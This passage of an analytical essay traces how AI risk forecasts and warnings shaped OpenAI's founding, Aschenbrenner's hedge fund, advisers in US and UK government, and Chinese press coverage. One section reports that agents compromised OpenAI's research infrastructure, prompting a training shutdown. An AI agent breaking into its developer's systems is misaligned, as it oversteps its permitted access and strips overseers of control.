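On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, told Musk he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", nine years before *Situational Awareness*. In June he proposed a laboratory that would create the first general AI, with safety as a "first-class requirement", and Musk agreed. In October he suggested a Safety Board that would act as a "second key" before the laboratory released anything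 dangerous. Musk wrote in November that he would give the project his time even at the expense of SpaceX and Tesla, because "action should follow belief" if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term existential threat.

The Decoder concluded from the emails that fear of Google and its laboratory DeepMind drove Musk from the outset, and the emails support that. Altman linked the rivalry to the danger of AI. He thought AI was coming anyway, so it mattered who built it. The two men also wanted a Safety Board, which they would not have needed if their only aim had been to compete with Google.

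Timing hardly came up in 2015, and the later estimates were the founders' own. In February 2016 Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, expected AI hardware to become ten times faster each year. He wrote that in as little as four years a single overnight experiment might use enough computation to produce AGI, given the right algorithm, which he thought would take another two to four years to find. He was arguing that OpenAI needed a great deal of money, so he had a reason to make AGI seem close.

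The best-known 2015 emails between Musk and Altman cite no book, essay or forecast about AI risk. That is weak evidence that such writing didn't influence them, because both men had already said publicly what they were reading and had little reason to cite it to each other. Musk had recommended the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014. Altman had praised it in a February 2015 blog post, where he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

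The evidence is weaker still because the lawyers chose exhibits to argue over who had wanted control and whether OpenAI had to remain a nonprofit, not over what the founders had read. *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial pitting Musk* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers telling them, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." OpenAI was also selective when it published its own collection of emails, stressing that Musk had questioned the nonprofit structure in November 2015. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that Musk lost in May 2026, but the verdict doesn't settle why the founders acted.

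One published warning appears in the correspondence, shortly after OpenAI's launch. On 2 January 2016 someone whose name is blacked out wrote to Musk that releasing AI code openly might make the world more dangerous, and linked to Scott Alexander's essay *Should AI Be Open?* Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders, and Sutskever replied within an hour. He summarised the essay's concern that someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware could use shared research to build an unsafe AI whose abilities then grew very quickly. Musk answered "Yup" to Sutskever's view that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime.

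This is much better evidence than a resemblance between an essay and a later policy, because it shows that the founders received the argument and records what they said about it. But it doesn't show that Alexander changed anyone's mind. Sutskever may already have planned to share less, and OpenAI later also had commercial reasons for secrecy.

### Whether warnings helped to start the companies

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI and had interested many people in it. He also called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, which The Spectator's *The end is nigh* repeats. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman wrote to Musk in a private text the same month, "I don't think OpenAI would have happened without you".

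Both remarks could be true, since a decision can depend on more than one person. But Altman was addressing or describing a critic each time. He was partly teasing Yudkowsky when he told him he had sped up the thing he most feared, and in the text to Musk he went on to say how much Musk's public attacks hurt. The credit to Musk is easier to check because the emails show him promising money and helping to recruit staff. The 2015 emails contain no comparable record of what Yudkowsky contributed to the decision.

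Altman's account of the period makes some influence more plausible. He recalled that AGI was so far outside the mainstream in 2014 that people were afraid to talk to him about starting an AGI effort (Fortune, 2025). When so few people took the subject seriously, one persistent writer could have had a large effect on who entered the field.

Yudkowsky's part in DeepMind's history is better documented, but it had less to do with warnings. In *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, Hagey (2025) describes how Yudkowsky inspired one of DeepMind's founders and helped connect the company with Thiel, an early investor. Yudkowsky originally wanted to hasten superhuman AI, so the people he interested in AGI may have been responding to his early enthusiasm. The introduction to Thiel would also have been just as useful from someone who had never published a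 warning.

The evidence that warnings contributed to OpenAI's founding is stronger. Musk and Altman had both publicly recommended a book about the danger of AI before they founded the company, and in private they cited that danger as a reason to act. Yudkowsky later wrote that the launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival", so if his warnings contributed, their influence was contrary to what he wanted. Altman accepted much of the warning but drew the opposite conclusion.

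It is harder to say whether OpenAI would have existed without the warnings. Musk testified in 2026 that "the reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist'", according to *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission* in The Indian Express. Page, a co-founder of Google, had supposedly objected to Musk's preference for humans over AI. That account suited Musk's case, but the insult is unlikely to have prompted him to fund a laboratory unless he was already worried about AI.

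Ambition is a serious alternative explanation for OpenAI's founding. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk left when he could not get total control (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026, *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial*). Musk later founded his own for-profit AI company, which the judge found ironic given the risks he described. Warnings probably contributed to OpenAI's founding and its early safety provisions, but people as ambitious as Musk and Altman might well have built a rival to Google anyway.

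### Aschenbrenner's fund

A forecast can also influence company building through investors. Within months of publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund with the same name. *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* (Goldman, 2026) described the fund as the essays turned into an investment thesis. Its first backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. The fund is good evidence of instrumental use, although Aschenbrenner was using his own forecast.

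Reports of its size vary widely because they measure different things.

| Date | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $255 million | Holdings in its public quarterly filing |
| End of 2025 | About $5.5 billion | The same |
| March 2026 | $13.7 billion | The same, including $8.5 billion in put options |
| March 2026 | $9.3 billion | Assets reported to the regulator |
| Mid-2026 | Over $20 billion | Assets under management, according to unnamed sources |

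*Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) reported that Aschenbrenner's fund had more than doubled its holdings in three months, but the entire increase was in put options on chip companies, which gain value when share prices fall. BitcoinMiningStock calculated that the fund's shares and bets on rising prices had fallen from $5.5 billion to $5.2 billion. 13F filings count an option at the value of the shares it covers, which is usually far more than the fund paid for the option.

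The main fund had raised about $1.8 billion from 93 investors by March 2026, so investment gains probably account for most of its later size. Barchart, citing the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, reported that the fund returned roughly 270% after fees in the first five months of 2026.

A large fund doesn't necessarily help companies build anything, because when it buys existing shares, the money goes to the previous owner. The company benefits only indirectly, if the purchase raises the share price and lets it sell new shares on better terms. According to TIKR, Nebius, a cloud-computing company in which the fund disclosed a stake in May 2026, pays for its expansion mostly through long-term contracts with customers. These include deals worth about $17 billion with Microsoft and $27 billion with Meta, both of which would have wanted more computing power without Aschenbrenner's essays.

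His effect may be larger at Anthropic, reportedly one of the fund's biggest positions, if the fund bought new shares directly from the company. A researcher would then have to ask whether another investor would have paid the same price.

For listed companies, she could compare the power companies and Bitcoin miners that the fund bought with similar ones that it didn't. Aschenbrenner chooses companies he expects to grow, so a simple comparison would overstate his influence. She could address this by using the fund's filings, which reveal purchases weeks after the fund makes them. If a company's shares jump on the day of a filing and its competitors' don't, investors are probably reacting to his name rather than to general AI news. She would still need to find out whether the company then raised money and built more than it had planned.

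### Why OpenAI slowed down

If outside forecasts had persuaded laboratories to slow down, the laboratories' explanations for slowing down would be a natural place to mention it. OpenAI's September 2026 statement on research acceleration cites no outside forecast in its section on the pace of development. The only outside research the statement relies on is Epoch AI's classification of research tasks.

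The reasons OpenAI gives concern its own systems. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down the service it used for training. After the Hugging Face attack, it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August, preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities led to further restrictions.

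The computing power OpenAI used for Astra-class models in this kind of training and experimentation fell by 59.2% the following week. But OpenAI used more for other models, which offset about 85% of the drop, so the total barely changed. The August restrictions slowed work on one class of model much more than they slowed OpenAI's research as a whole.

This fits the capability-shock explanation, at least for OpenAI. Anthropic's chief executive called for a global slowdown the same month, possibly for different reasons. Forecasts and warnings could also have influenced OpenAI earlier, when it defined "critical" capabilities in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it later used to judge Astra. Early drafts of that policy might show which outside writing OpenAI used.

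In the statement, OpenAI also admits that it doesn't yet know how to safely reach full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI. Yudkowsky was writing about that danger long before OpenAI existed. OpenAI's staff may have learned what to worry about from years of such writing, though they stopped training only after a break-in.

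## People or documents as the channel into government

Governments can get an idea by reading about it or by hiring someone who already believes it. Critics of the AI forecasts have complained most about the hiring. They say a foundation that feared catastrophic AI paid for congressional aides and think tank researchers, who then helped write American policy. If the critics are right, a forecast could influence a senator who has never read it.

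### Three explanations and what they predict

If forecasts influence government through documents, they should change the minds of officials with no connection to the forecasters, and the effect should outlast staff turnover because new officials can read the same documents. If the influence comes through people, the ideas should appear in the offices that hire them and fade when they leave. Officials may also hire people who already share their views, in which case neither the adviser nor the forecast changed much.

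| Situation | If documents carry influence | If people carry it | If officials hire people who agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adviser is about to arrive | The office changes when someone there reads the forecast, whoever it hires | The office does not yet share the adviser's view | The office already shares it |
| An office never hires from the forecasters' circle | It changes if people there read the forecast | It stays as it was | It keeps whatever view it had |
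| The adviser leaves and the official stays | The idea survives | The idea fades | The idea survives, and the next adviser shares it |
| The official leaves and the adviser stays | The idea survives | The idea survives | The idea fades |

A document can also influence people before they enter government. A student may read a forecast, decide to work on AI policy and become a senator's aide. Someone who studied only the senator's office would credit the aide with an effect that began with the forecast.

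The best-known account of influence through experts is the political scientist Peter Haas's 1992 description of *epistemic communities*, networks of professionals who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy aim. Officials turn to these networks when a problem is too new or technical for them to judge alone. AI researchers disagree too much about catastrophe to fit this description, but the smaller group who worry about it fits fairly well. In 1984 John Kingdon described *policy entrepreneurs*, who keep a proposal ready and wait for a "policy window", a moment when officials are looking for one. ChatGPT's release could have opened such a window and given anyone with a proposal ready the best chance of shaping the policy.

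### Horizon's fellows

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), published by Politico in October 2023, reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The same foundation had asked Cotra for Biological Anchors. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Bordelon says the foundation effectively created in 2022. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license companies developing advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

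Most of the people Bordelon approached played down the fellows' role. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the program pursued no particular policy goals and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said the foundation had taken no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. In a document last updated in August 2022, however, the foundation said the program would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but that it also valued ideological diversity. One senator's office said senior aides supervised its fellow, and another said its fellow had little to do with AI policy. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the senator's fellow was working on the licensing plan, but said Blumenthal made his own decisions.

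Bordelon has strong evidence that the fellows had access. Photographs show two fellows inside a Senate forum on AI that was closed to the press, and Open Philanthropy's own description of the program mentioned drafting legislation. But he doesn't identify any clause a fellow wrote or any senator a fellow persuaded. Licensing, the policy that worried his sources most, had other supporters. Sam Altman had urged Congress to adopt it, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed it with Blumenthal. Jack Clark of Anthropic, a company with close personal ties to the foundation, publicly opposed it, and Congress never passed it.

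It is also hard to rule out that offices hire fellows who already agree with them. Horizon's founder told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellows and host organisations talk to each other until both see a fit, so each office has chosen its fellow. An effective altruism job board advertised the *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, so Horizon may also attract like-minded applicants without screening for them. But some fellows have published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, so a senator who hires one of them may hear views opposed to the foundation's.

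Many of the other advisers arrived only after ChatGPT's release. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) described several groups that had opened within a few months, mostly with links to effective altruism. One said it had met two dozen lawmakers within about two months of its launch. Lawmakers had become curious about AI, as Kingdon's theory would predict, and the same curiosity could have led them to read a forecast.

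### RAND and the 2023 order

Open Philanthropy also funded RAND, which advises the government. In April 2023 it gave $5.5 million for RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion. Another $10.5 million followed in October, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, and a separate $10 million went to biosecurity research. Open Philanthropy said Matheny's earlier work, including in the White House, had impressed it, so the money is poor evidence that the foundation changed his mind.

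RAND's part in Biden's October 2023 order is better evidence of influence on a decision. In a letter to Matheny published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz wrote that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help with the order days before Biden signed it. A RAND spokesperson later described this help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz, who opposed the order and portrayed it as part of a censorship campaign, also cited a Politico report that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4, on safety. According to a chart by the law firm Brownstein, that section's requirements included making developers of the most powerful models report the results of safety tests.

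His letter adds that the order contained all six recommendations a senior RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, had made to a Senate subcommittee. The match is weaker evidence of influence than it seems, because Alstott testified on 19 September 2023, six weeks before Biden signed the order, when the drafting was probably well advanced. He may have recommended measures he already expected to see in it. An earlier plan of his didn't become policy. According to Bordelon, Alstott claimed in an April email to have shared a detailed licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff members. The order required reports instead, though a licensing system would probably have needed legislation from Congress.

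If Politico's account is right, people in this network wrote part of a presidential order, which is much more than having access to officials. Biden might still have signed a similar order without them. Officials who ask an outside organisation for draft text have usually already decided to act, and Matheny and Alstott had both worked in Biden's White House, so the officials knew whose advice they were getting. Some accounts gave RAND a larger role than the evidence supports. The Daily Beast, for example, corrected an opinion article that said RAND had drafted the order. None of this reporting shows that anyone at RAND used Biological Anchors or another named forecast when working on the order.

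The controls on chip exports to China are a useful comparison because ChatGPT can't account for them. The Biden administration introduced them in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used public-records requests to show that Matheny, while at the White House, had hired Ben Buchanan to work on AI policy. Buchanan came from a Georgetown University center that Matheny had founded and Open Philanthropy almost entirely funded. Semafor later called Buchanan one of the key architects of the controls. This is the sequence we would expect if people were the channel into government.

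But Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had worked throughout his career to keep the United States ahead of China in AI, and that he answered only to the president and senior White House staff. Matheny presumably knew Buchanan's views when he hired him. The newspaper acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them. A record of the White House's plans for chips before Buchanan arrived would show whether he brought the policy or was hired to carry it out.

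### Britain's taskforce

Between March and September 2023, the British government shifted its emphasis toward AI safety. Its March white paper described existential risks from AI as "high impact, low probability" and said little else about them. In April the technology investor Ian Hogarth warned in the Financial Times of a race to build "God-like AI", and by June he was chair of the government's new AI taskforce. The government had originally meant the taskforce to build Britain's own AI capability, but under Hogarth the taskforce focused more on safety. In September the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce.

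Many of the taskforce's appointees came from organisations that already worried about catastrophe. Three of its first four partner organisations had received money from donors linked to effective altruism. One of the three, the Center for AI Safety, had organised the extinction statement. David Krueger, a researcher who joined the taskforce, had a $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy to work on reducing the risk of human extinction. Yoshua Bengio became an adviser, as did several national security figures. Matt Clifford, who advised the taskforce and represented the prime minister in preparations for the Bletchley summit, had told an effective altruism conference in June that people who cared about AI safety should consider joining the government.

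A government spokesperson disputed that effective altruism had influenced the government's AI policy, and said the taskforce was concerned with the technology's benefits as well as its risks. Another statement described Clifford as "not part of the core Effective Altruism movement". These denials are weak evidence, because few governments would admit that a controversial movement had shaped their policy. They could still be accurate, since civil servants can share effective altruists' concerns about AI without having learned them from the movement.

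The government announced the taskforce and its £100 million before appointing Hogarth, so he can't have caused either, which rules out the strongest version of the critics' claim. He could still have changed what the taskforce did with the money. But he had published his warning in an essay two months before his appointment, so ministers may have picked him because they wanted a chair who worried about safety. In that case, the essay would have influenced policy by getting him the job. A job description written before he was chosen would help to settle this, because if it already emphasised safety, the government had changed its mind before he arrived.

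Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who identifies as an effective altruist, doubted that his colleagues had become more persuasive. He said groups concerned with existential risk had been petitioning the government for years, and that it had grown more receptive because "the world's gotten worse". If the same people had made similar arguments for years without success, something else must have helped them in 2023.

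### A paper with its authors in the room

In July 2023 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, helped write the paper on frontier AI regulation that gave 10²⁶ operations as an example of a threshold. Other contributors included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. According to a CLTR memo, the think tank presented the paper at 10 Downing Street to the prime minister's special advisers on AI and two senior officials from the technology department. Jess Whittlestone, CLTR's head of AI policy, who co-wrote the paper, was already informally advising several teams in that department and was about to join it one day a week until the summit.

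In September the government said that the summit would concentrate on frontier AI. The memo is good evidence of exposure because it records identifiable officials hearing the argument from people who could answer their questions. It is weaker evidence that this exposure shaped the summit, because four AI companies had founded the Frontier Model Forum in July, and officials could have picked up both the word "frontier" and the idea from them. The paper also discussed licensing, which the government didn't adopt. So in both countries the network did better at getting attention for dangerous future models than at getting the licensing rule some of its members wanted.

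To separate the paper's effect from its authors' influence, researchers would need to find officials who had read it but missed the presentation. The AI Futures Project could set up a similar comparison for AI 2027 by allocating places in its wargames by lottery and giving the scenario to some of the officials who didn't get a place. Interviews six months later could show how much the authors' presence added to what officials learned by reading.

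### What a map of ties can show

Much of the evidence about these networks consists of ties between people and organisations. Researchers using *network analysis* record a tie wherever two of them share an employer, grant, meeting or publication. They then look for those with the most ties and those that connect otherwise unconnected groups. CLTR, for example, connected Downing Street to AI companies through one paper and one presentation.

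Each kind of record has gaps. Employment records show where fellows work but rarely what they work on. The charity adviser Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* credits Horizon with placing more than 50 fellows in policy roles, but that number measures only access. Funding data may not identify the original donor. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* found $30.1 million in grants to Horizon in tax filings from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who also fund Open Philanthropy, gave 39% of it, but the next two largest sources mainly pass on money for other donors. British ministers publish logs of their meetings with outside organisations, but these usually omit think tanks' meetings with special advisers. Co-authorship shows that people worked together, but not that they agreed with everything in the paper.

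The more serious problem is that a tie between two people doesn't show that one influenced the other. People tend to form ties with those who agree with them, so the map looks much the same whether an aide persuaded a senator or the senator hired an aide he agreed with. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) say that close ties between JD Vance and the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped move concern about existential risk to the center of American policymaking. But Andreessen wrote a manifesto for faster technology, so if he influenced Vance at all, he more plausibly made him less worried.

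A map also depends on where the researcher starts. One that begins with Open Philanthropy's grants will put Open Philanthropy in the middle. In *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Lazzaro (2023) noted that five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million lobbying the federal government in 2022, against the roughly $3 million that Open Philanthropy set aside that year for Horizon's first fellows. The Revolving Door Project instead tracks the people who make AI policy for Trump and their financial interests. To measure the fellows' effect, a researcher could compare offices that got a Horizon fellow with those that asked for one but didn't get one, using bills and speeches from before and after the fellows arrived.

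### What survived January 2025

When Trump took office on 20 January 2025, Biden's appointees left, but the forecasts they might have read stayed online. If forecasts influenced government mainly through people, the policies that the network had promoted should then have faded, though new officials could still have read the documents and been persuaded. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit covering the period up to 27 August 2026, helps show which policies survived.

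| Biden-era policy | What the Trump administration did |
|---|---|
| The 2023 order, with its reporting rule for large models | Revoked it on the first day |
| The AI Safety Institute, which tested models | Renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which still tests them |
| Controls on chip exports to China | Kept most of them, with some loosening |
| Limits on chip exports to most of the world, issued in Biden's last week | Rescinded them |
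| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA in federally funded research | Left the 2024 framework in place without the stronger enforcement it had planned |
| Shared computing for academic researchers | Kept and expanded it |

The Washington Examiner reported that Trump had rescinded the rule restricting chip exports, while the Wilson Center found no major revisions to Biden's controls. They were probably describing the two different chip policies in the table.

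Trump's revocation of the order is weak evidence for any explanation, because a change of party would very likely have ended the order whichever channel had produced it. Trump had campaigned on repealing it, and the same document revoked dozens of Biden's other orders, on subjects such as immigration and climate. The revocation is still consistent with the people explanation, since the section RAND had reportedly helped to draft was lost when the officials who had asked for help left office.

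The survival of model testing seems to support documents as the channel, but the new administration had its own reasons to keep it. All three CAISI evaluations that the Wilson Center mentions concern Chinese models, which suits an administration trying to win a race with China. The institute also had staff and routines that didn't depend on political appointees. The computing program also survived, although it has nothing to do with catastrophe, so survival alone doesn't show that anyone had accepted the warnings.

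Comparing provisions within the old order would partly control for the change of party. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network's staff had promoted 20 provisions and had no part in another 20. If 6 of the first group and 12 of the second survived, the first group's loss of its sponsors might explain the gap, because the change of party threatened both groups. The comparison would still mislead if Republicans particularly disliked the safety provisions, so a researcher should also analyse separately the provisions Republicans had criticised before the election.

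The test is also flawed because the network did not leave Washington. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records another $2.5 million in May 2025 for Matheny to spend. A Horizon advertisement carried by Rutgers lists placements at the White House and the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. In May 2026, more than 60 figures loyal to Trump, including Steve Bannon, sent him a letter asking him to require government approval of the most powerful models before release. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* traces the campaign behind the letter to effective altruists and repeats a claim that their movement had hired Republican-connected lobbyists, though the signatories may have come to their view by reading or watching the news.

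Some officials had grown suspicious of the ideas because of who promoted them. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg 2025). An official who believes that may ignore a forecast once he learns who paid for it, so the network behind a document can reduce its influence as well as increase it. Sacks left his post in March 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project. In June Trump signed the order on early government access to frontier models, though the White House insisted that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models" (Fortune 2026). Sacks's departure could help explain the order, but so could Mythos, which appeared between the two events. Sacks also reportedly called Trump about the order after leaving, so an adviser can still have influence after he leaves his job.

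Britain's change of government in July 2024 comes closer to the case in which the officials leave and the advisers stay. Labour replaced the Conservatives, but Hogarth remained chair of the taskforce, which had by then become the AI Safety Institute. The institute also survived, and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. This is only mild evidence against the idea that the Conservatives had merely hired people who agreed with them, because Labour had promised in its manifesto to regulate the most powerful models.

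The best evidence for documents as the channel comes from readers outside these networks. Vance read AI 2027 in an administration whose AI adviser despised the forecasters' allies, and von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement to the European Parliament, but nobody has traced a decision by either of them to these documents. People in the network got closer to decisions, through RAND's drafts and Buchanan's work on chips, but the officials who brought them in may already have wanted what they offered. Career officials who worked at the American institute before and after January 2025 could provide better evidence. They would know whether their new superiors kept testing models because of something they had read, because a staff member persuaded them, or because they wanted to know what Chinese models could do.

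## How Chinese policy debate received Western forecasts

One critic of *Situational Awareness* told Fortune that talk of a race to AGI becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy. That would require people in Beijing to hear the talk and respond to it. The title of Hanania's *Will Leopold Awaken the Chinese Giant* raises the same possibility. The networks that placed advisers in Washington and London had no fellows in Chinese ministries, so a Western forecast that influenced Beijing probably did so through its text or through Chinese people who had read it.

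### Attention and adoption

The *reception* of a foreign text can include translating it, selecting parts of it, reinterpreting it to suit local concerns, or rejecting it. AI 2027 met all four responses in China within about two weeks. Somebody posted a full machine translation, which about a hundred people viewed. A popular news account summarised the scenario but left out the Chinese figures in the story. Some readers took it as a document about American politics, and others called it half science fiction.

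None of this is adoption, which would require a Chinese institution to use something from the forecast in a decision. A government can also adopt an idea from a forecast even if the public never discussed it, so evidence from China needs sorting by how close each source is to a decision.

| Source | Closeness to decisions | Public evidence about the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Party and State Council documents | They set policy | No known reference to *Situational Awareness* or AI 2027 |
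| Ministry statements | They explain policy, often to foreigners | Nothing on the American Manhattan Project proposal in the next day's Foreign Ministry briefing |
| State think tanks | Their staff advise ministries | One expert's article on that proposal |
| Academics | Some advise the government | Two prominent scholars joined a US senator's panel on existential risk in April 2026 |
| Company leaders | They run the projects, and officials consult some of them | Some founders want to build AGI, but nobody has traced this to a Western forecast |
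| Technology media | Officials and engineers may read them | Dozens of articles, a few with more than 100,000 views |

Most of the evidence comes from the bottom of the table, where it is least informative about policy. Foreigners also depend on translators to find it. Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, reports on Chinese safety research, the newsletter ChinAI translates articles and essays, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translates official documents. They all choose what to cover, and their readers are mostly interested in AI safety or in competition with China. English readers are therefore more likely to see a Chinese article about superintelligence than a provincial plan for AI in factories, even if officials in the province read only the plan.

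### Summaries without China

AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) has the largest count of Chinese coverage, with more than 60 mainland sources on *Situational Awareness*, AI 2027 and two other Western essays about advanced AI. It counts 13 articles on *Situational Awareness*, with probably hundreds of thousands of readers, and more than 20 on AI 2027, with probably over a million. Major technology and financial outlets, including Sina Finance and the 21st Century Business Herald, covered both. Some of the articles on *Situational Awareness* appeared about a year after its publication, when the returns of Aschenbrenner's hedge fund made news, so their readers may have wanted investment ideas more than a view on AGI.

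The original texts appear to be freely available in China, but Chinese summaries often left out what they said about China. AI Frontiers found that only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays. The share was higher for AI 2027, at 60%, though most articles that raised the subject did so only in passing.

The most widely distributed early Chinese article on AI 2027 omitted every event involving China from its timeline of the scenario. AI Era (新智元), a WeChat account with millions of followers, published the article on 4 April 2025, less than a day after the scenario came out. Its headline described a doomsday timeline in which humans become "NPCs", the background characters in a video game. The article listed AI's advances month by month and ended by quoting critics who found the scenario unscientific. Sina Finance and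 The Paper, a state-run news site, republished it.

AI Era also said the report was 76 pages long, when it was 71. Several later Chinese posts repeated the wrong page count, so their writers probably copied AI Era or one another and may not have studied the scenario themselves.

Smaller sites gave fuller accounts. One blogger covered the Chinese espionage in AI 2027 and China's eventual betrayal by its own AI, but mildly disguised the country as "East Big" (东大). Another post presented the scenario as a science fiction article, but was among the most faithful summaries and included the parts about Taiwan. It had 24 views after two weeks. On the video site Bilibili, someone posted the first 46 minutes of a long podcast interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander, stopping before the section on the race with China.

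Readers were more outspoken on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site where a thread about AI 2027 passed 155,000 views within two weeks. Many objected to China's role as the antagonist. Some suspected that the forecast was an attempt to influence American policy, and its authors would describe their aim in similar terms. One contributor linked it to an "AGI Manhattan Consensus" around OpenAI and doubted its assumptions about how hard alignment would be. Another took it more seriously because of Kokotajlo's earlier predictions. The scenario has China "waking up" to AGI in mid-2026, and a writer on Tencent News asked whether this had happened earlier than forecast.

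AI Frontiers argues that individual writers and editors made most of the cuts, noting that the originals are accessible and that some articles discuss China openly. That is plausible, and writers may also have been catering to technology readers. But Wall Street News (华尔街见闻), a financial news site, made one quite precise cut, translating nearly all of a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei but dropping the paragraph that named the Chinese Communist Party as a threat.

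The study describes the coverage as serious and sympathetic, but 85% of its sources took no position on the essays. Editors may summarise a frightening American forecast because they believe it or because they know it will attract readers. The study also cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whose research on Chinese AI regulation describes how Chinese academics, journalists and company researchers absorb foreign debates and feed them into rule-making. Forecasts could reach policy this way, but showing that one did would require a Chinese adviser's memo or a draft rule that drew on it, and no such document is public.

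The omissions weaken the claim that forecasts spread race fever through the Chinese press. Someone who read only AI Era's article would have learned that superintelligence might arrive in 2027, but not that the forecast predicted a race for it between China and the United States. The article could have made readers feel that time was short, but they would have needed other sources, of which there were plenty, to learn that Americans saw China as the opponent.

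### The Manhattan Project proposal

On 19 November 2024, the US commission called for a Manhattan Project-like program to build AGI. The call was more likely to provoke Beijing than either forecast, because it came from an official body and named China as the rival. Yet no question or answer about it appears in the transcript of the Foreign Ministry's regular briefing the next day (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 20, 2024*, 2024). Reporters asked about other topics, including Taiwan, Russian nuclear doctrine and the trial of Jimmy Lai.

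This silence is very weak evidence of indifference. The ministry's spokespeople mostly answer reporters' questions, and the ministry doesn't publish every exchange. The briefing took place hours after the commission released its report in Washington.

Six weeks later, Global Times published a reply by a writer closer to the government, who worked at the China Center for Information Industry Development, a think tank under the industry ministry. *US Manhattan Project-style AI plan exposes its urge to maintain tech dominance* (2024) said the plan aimed to preserve American dominance and that its prospects were unclear. It drew three lessons for other countries: treat technological innovation as a strategic priority, plan for the long term, and concentrate resources on major challenges.

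The article's use of the commission's proposal looks symbolic. An expert at a state institution read about an American crash program and concluded that governments should mobilise, but he hardly needed the commission to suggest this, because concentrating resources on big tasks has been a Communist Party slogan for decades. A critic of the race could still cite the article as a sign of the expected reaction. The expert also reinterpreted the proposal's goal, describing AGI as a way to automate production, support decisions and stimulate industries such as cloud computing, without mentioning loss of control or a decisive military advantage. The article appeared in English, in a Party-owned newspaper's edition for foreigners, so it may be better evidence of what China wanted Americans to read than of what the ministry was discussing.

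### Chinese plans before and after

If the American forecasts pushed China into a race, official plans should have changed after *Situational Awareness* appeared in June 2024 or after AI 2027 appeared in April 2025. The new plans would make AGI a national goal, and might also call for Chinese laboratories to merge or pool their computing power, as they do in the AI 2027 story.

| Date | Official text | What it says |
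|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | State Council plan for a new generation of AI | China should lead the world by 2030, and AGI appears once, as a topic for mathematical research |
| April 2023 | Politburo meeting | China should value the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* and guard against risks |
| April 2025 | Xi Jinping at a Politburo study session | AI is a strategic technology, with an emphasis on applications and no mention of AGI |
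| August 2025 | State Council's "AI Plus" policy | Smart devices and AI agents should pass 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030 |
| October 2025 | Party proposals for the next five-year plan | China should carry out AI Plus fully and lead in industrial applications |

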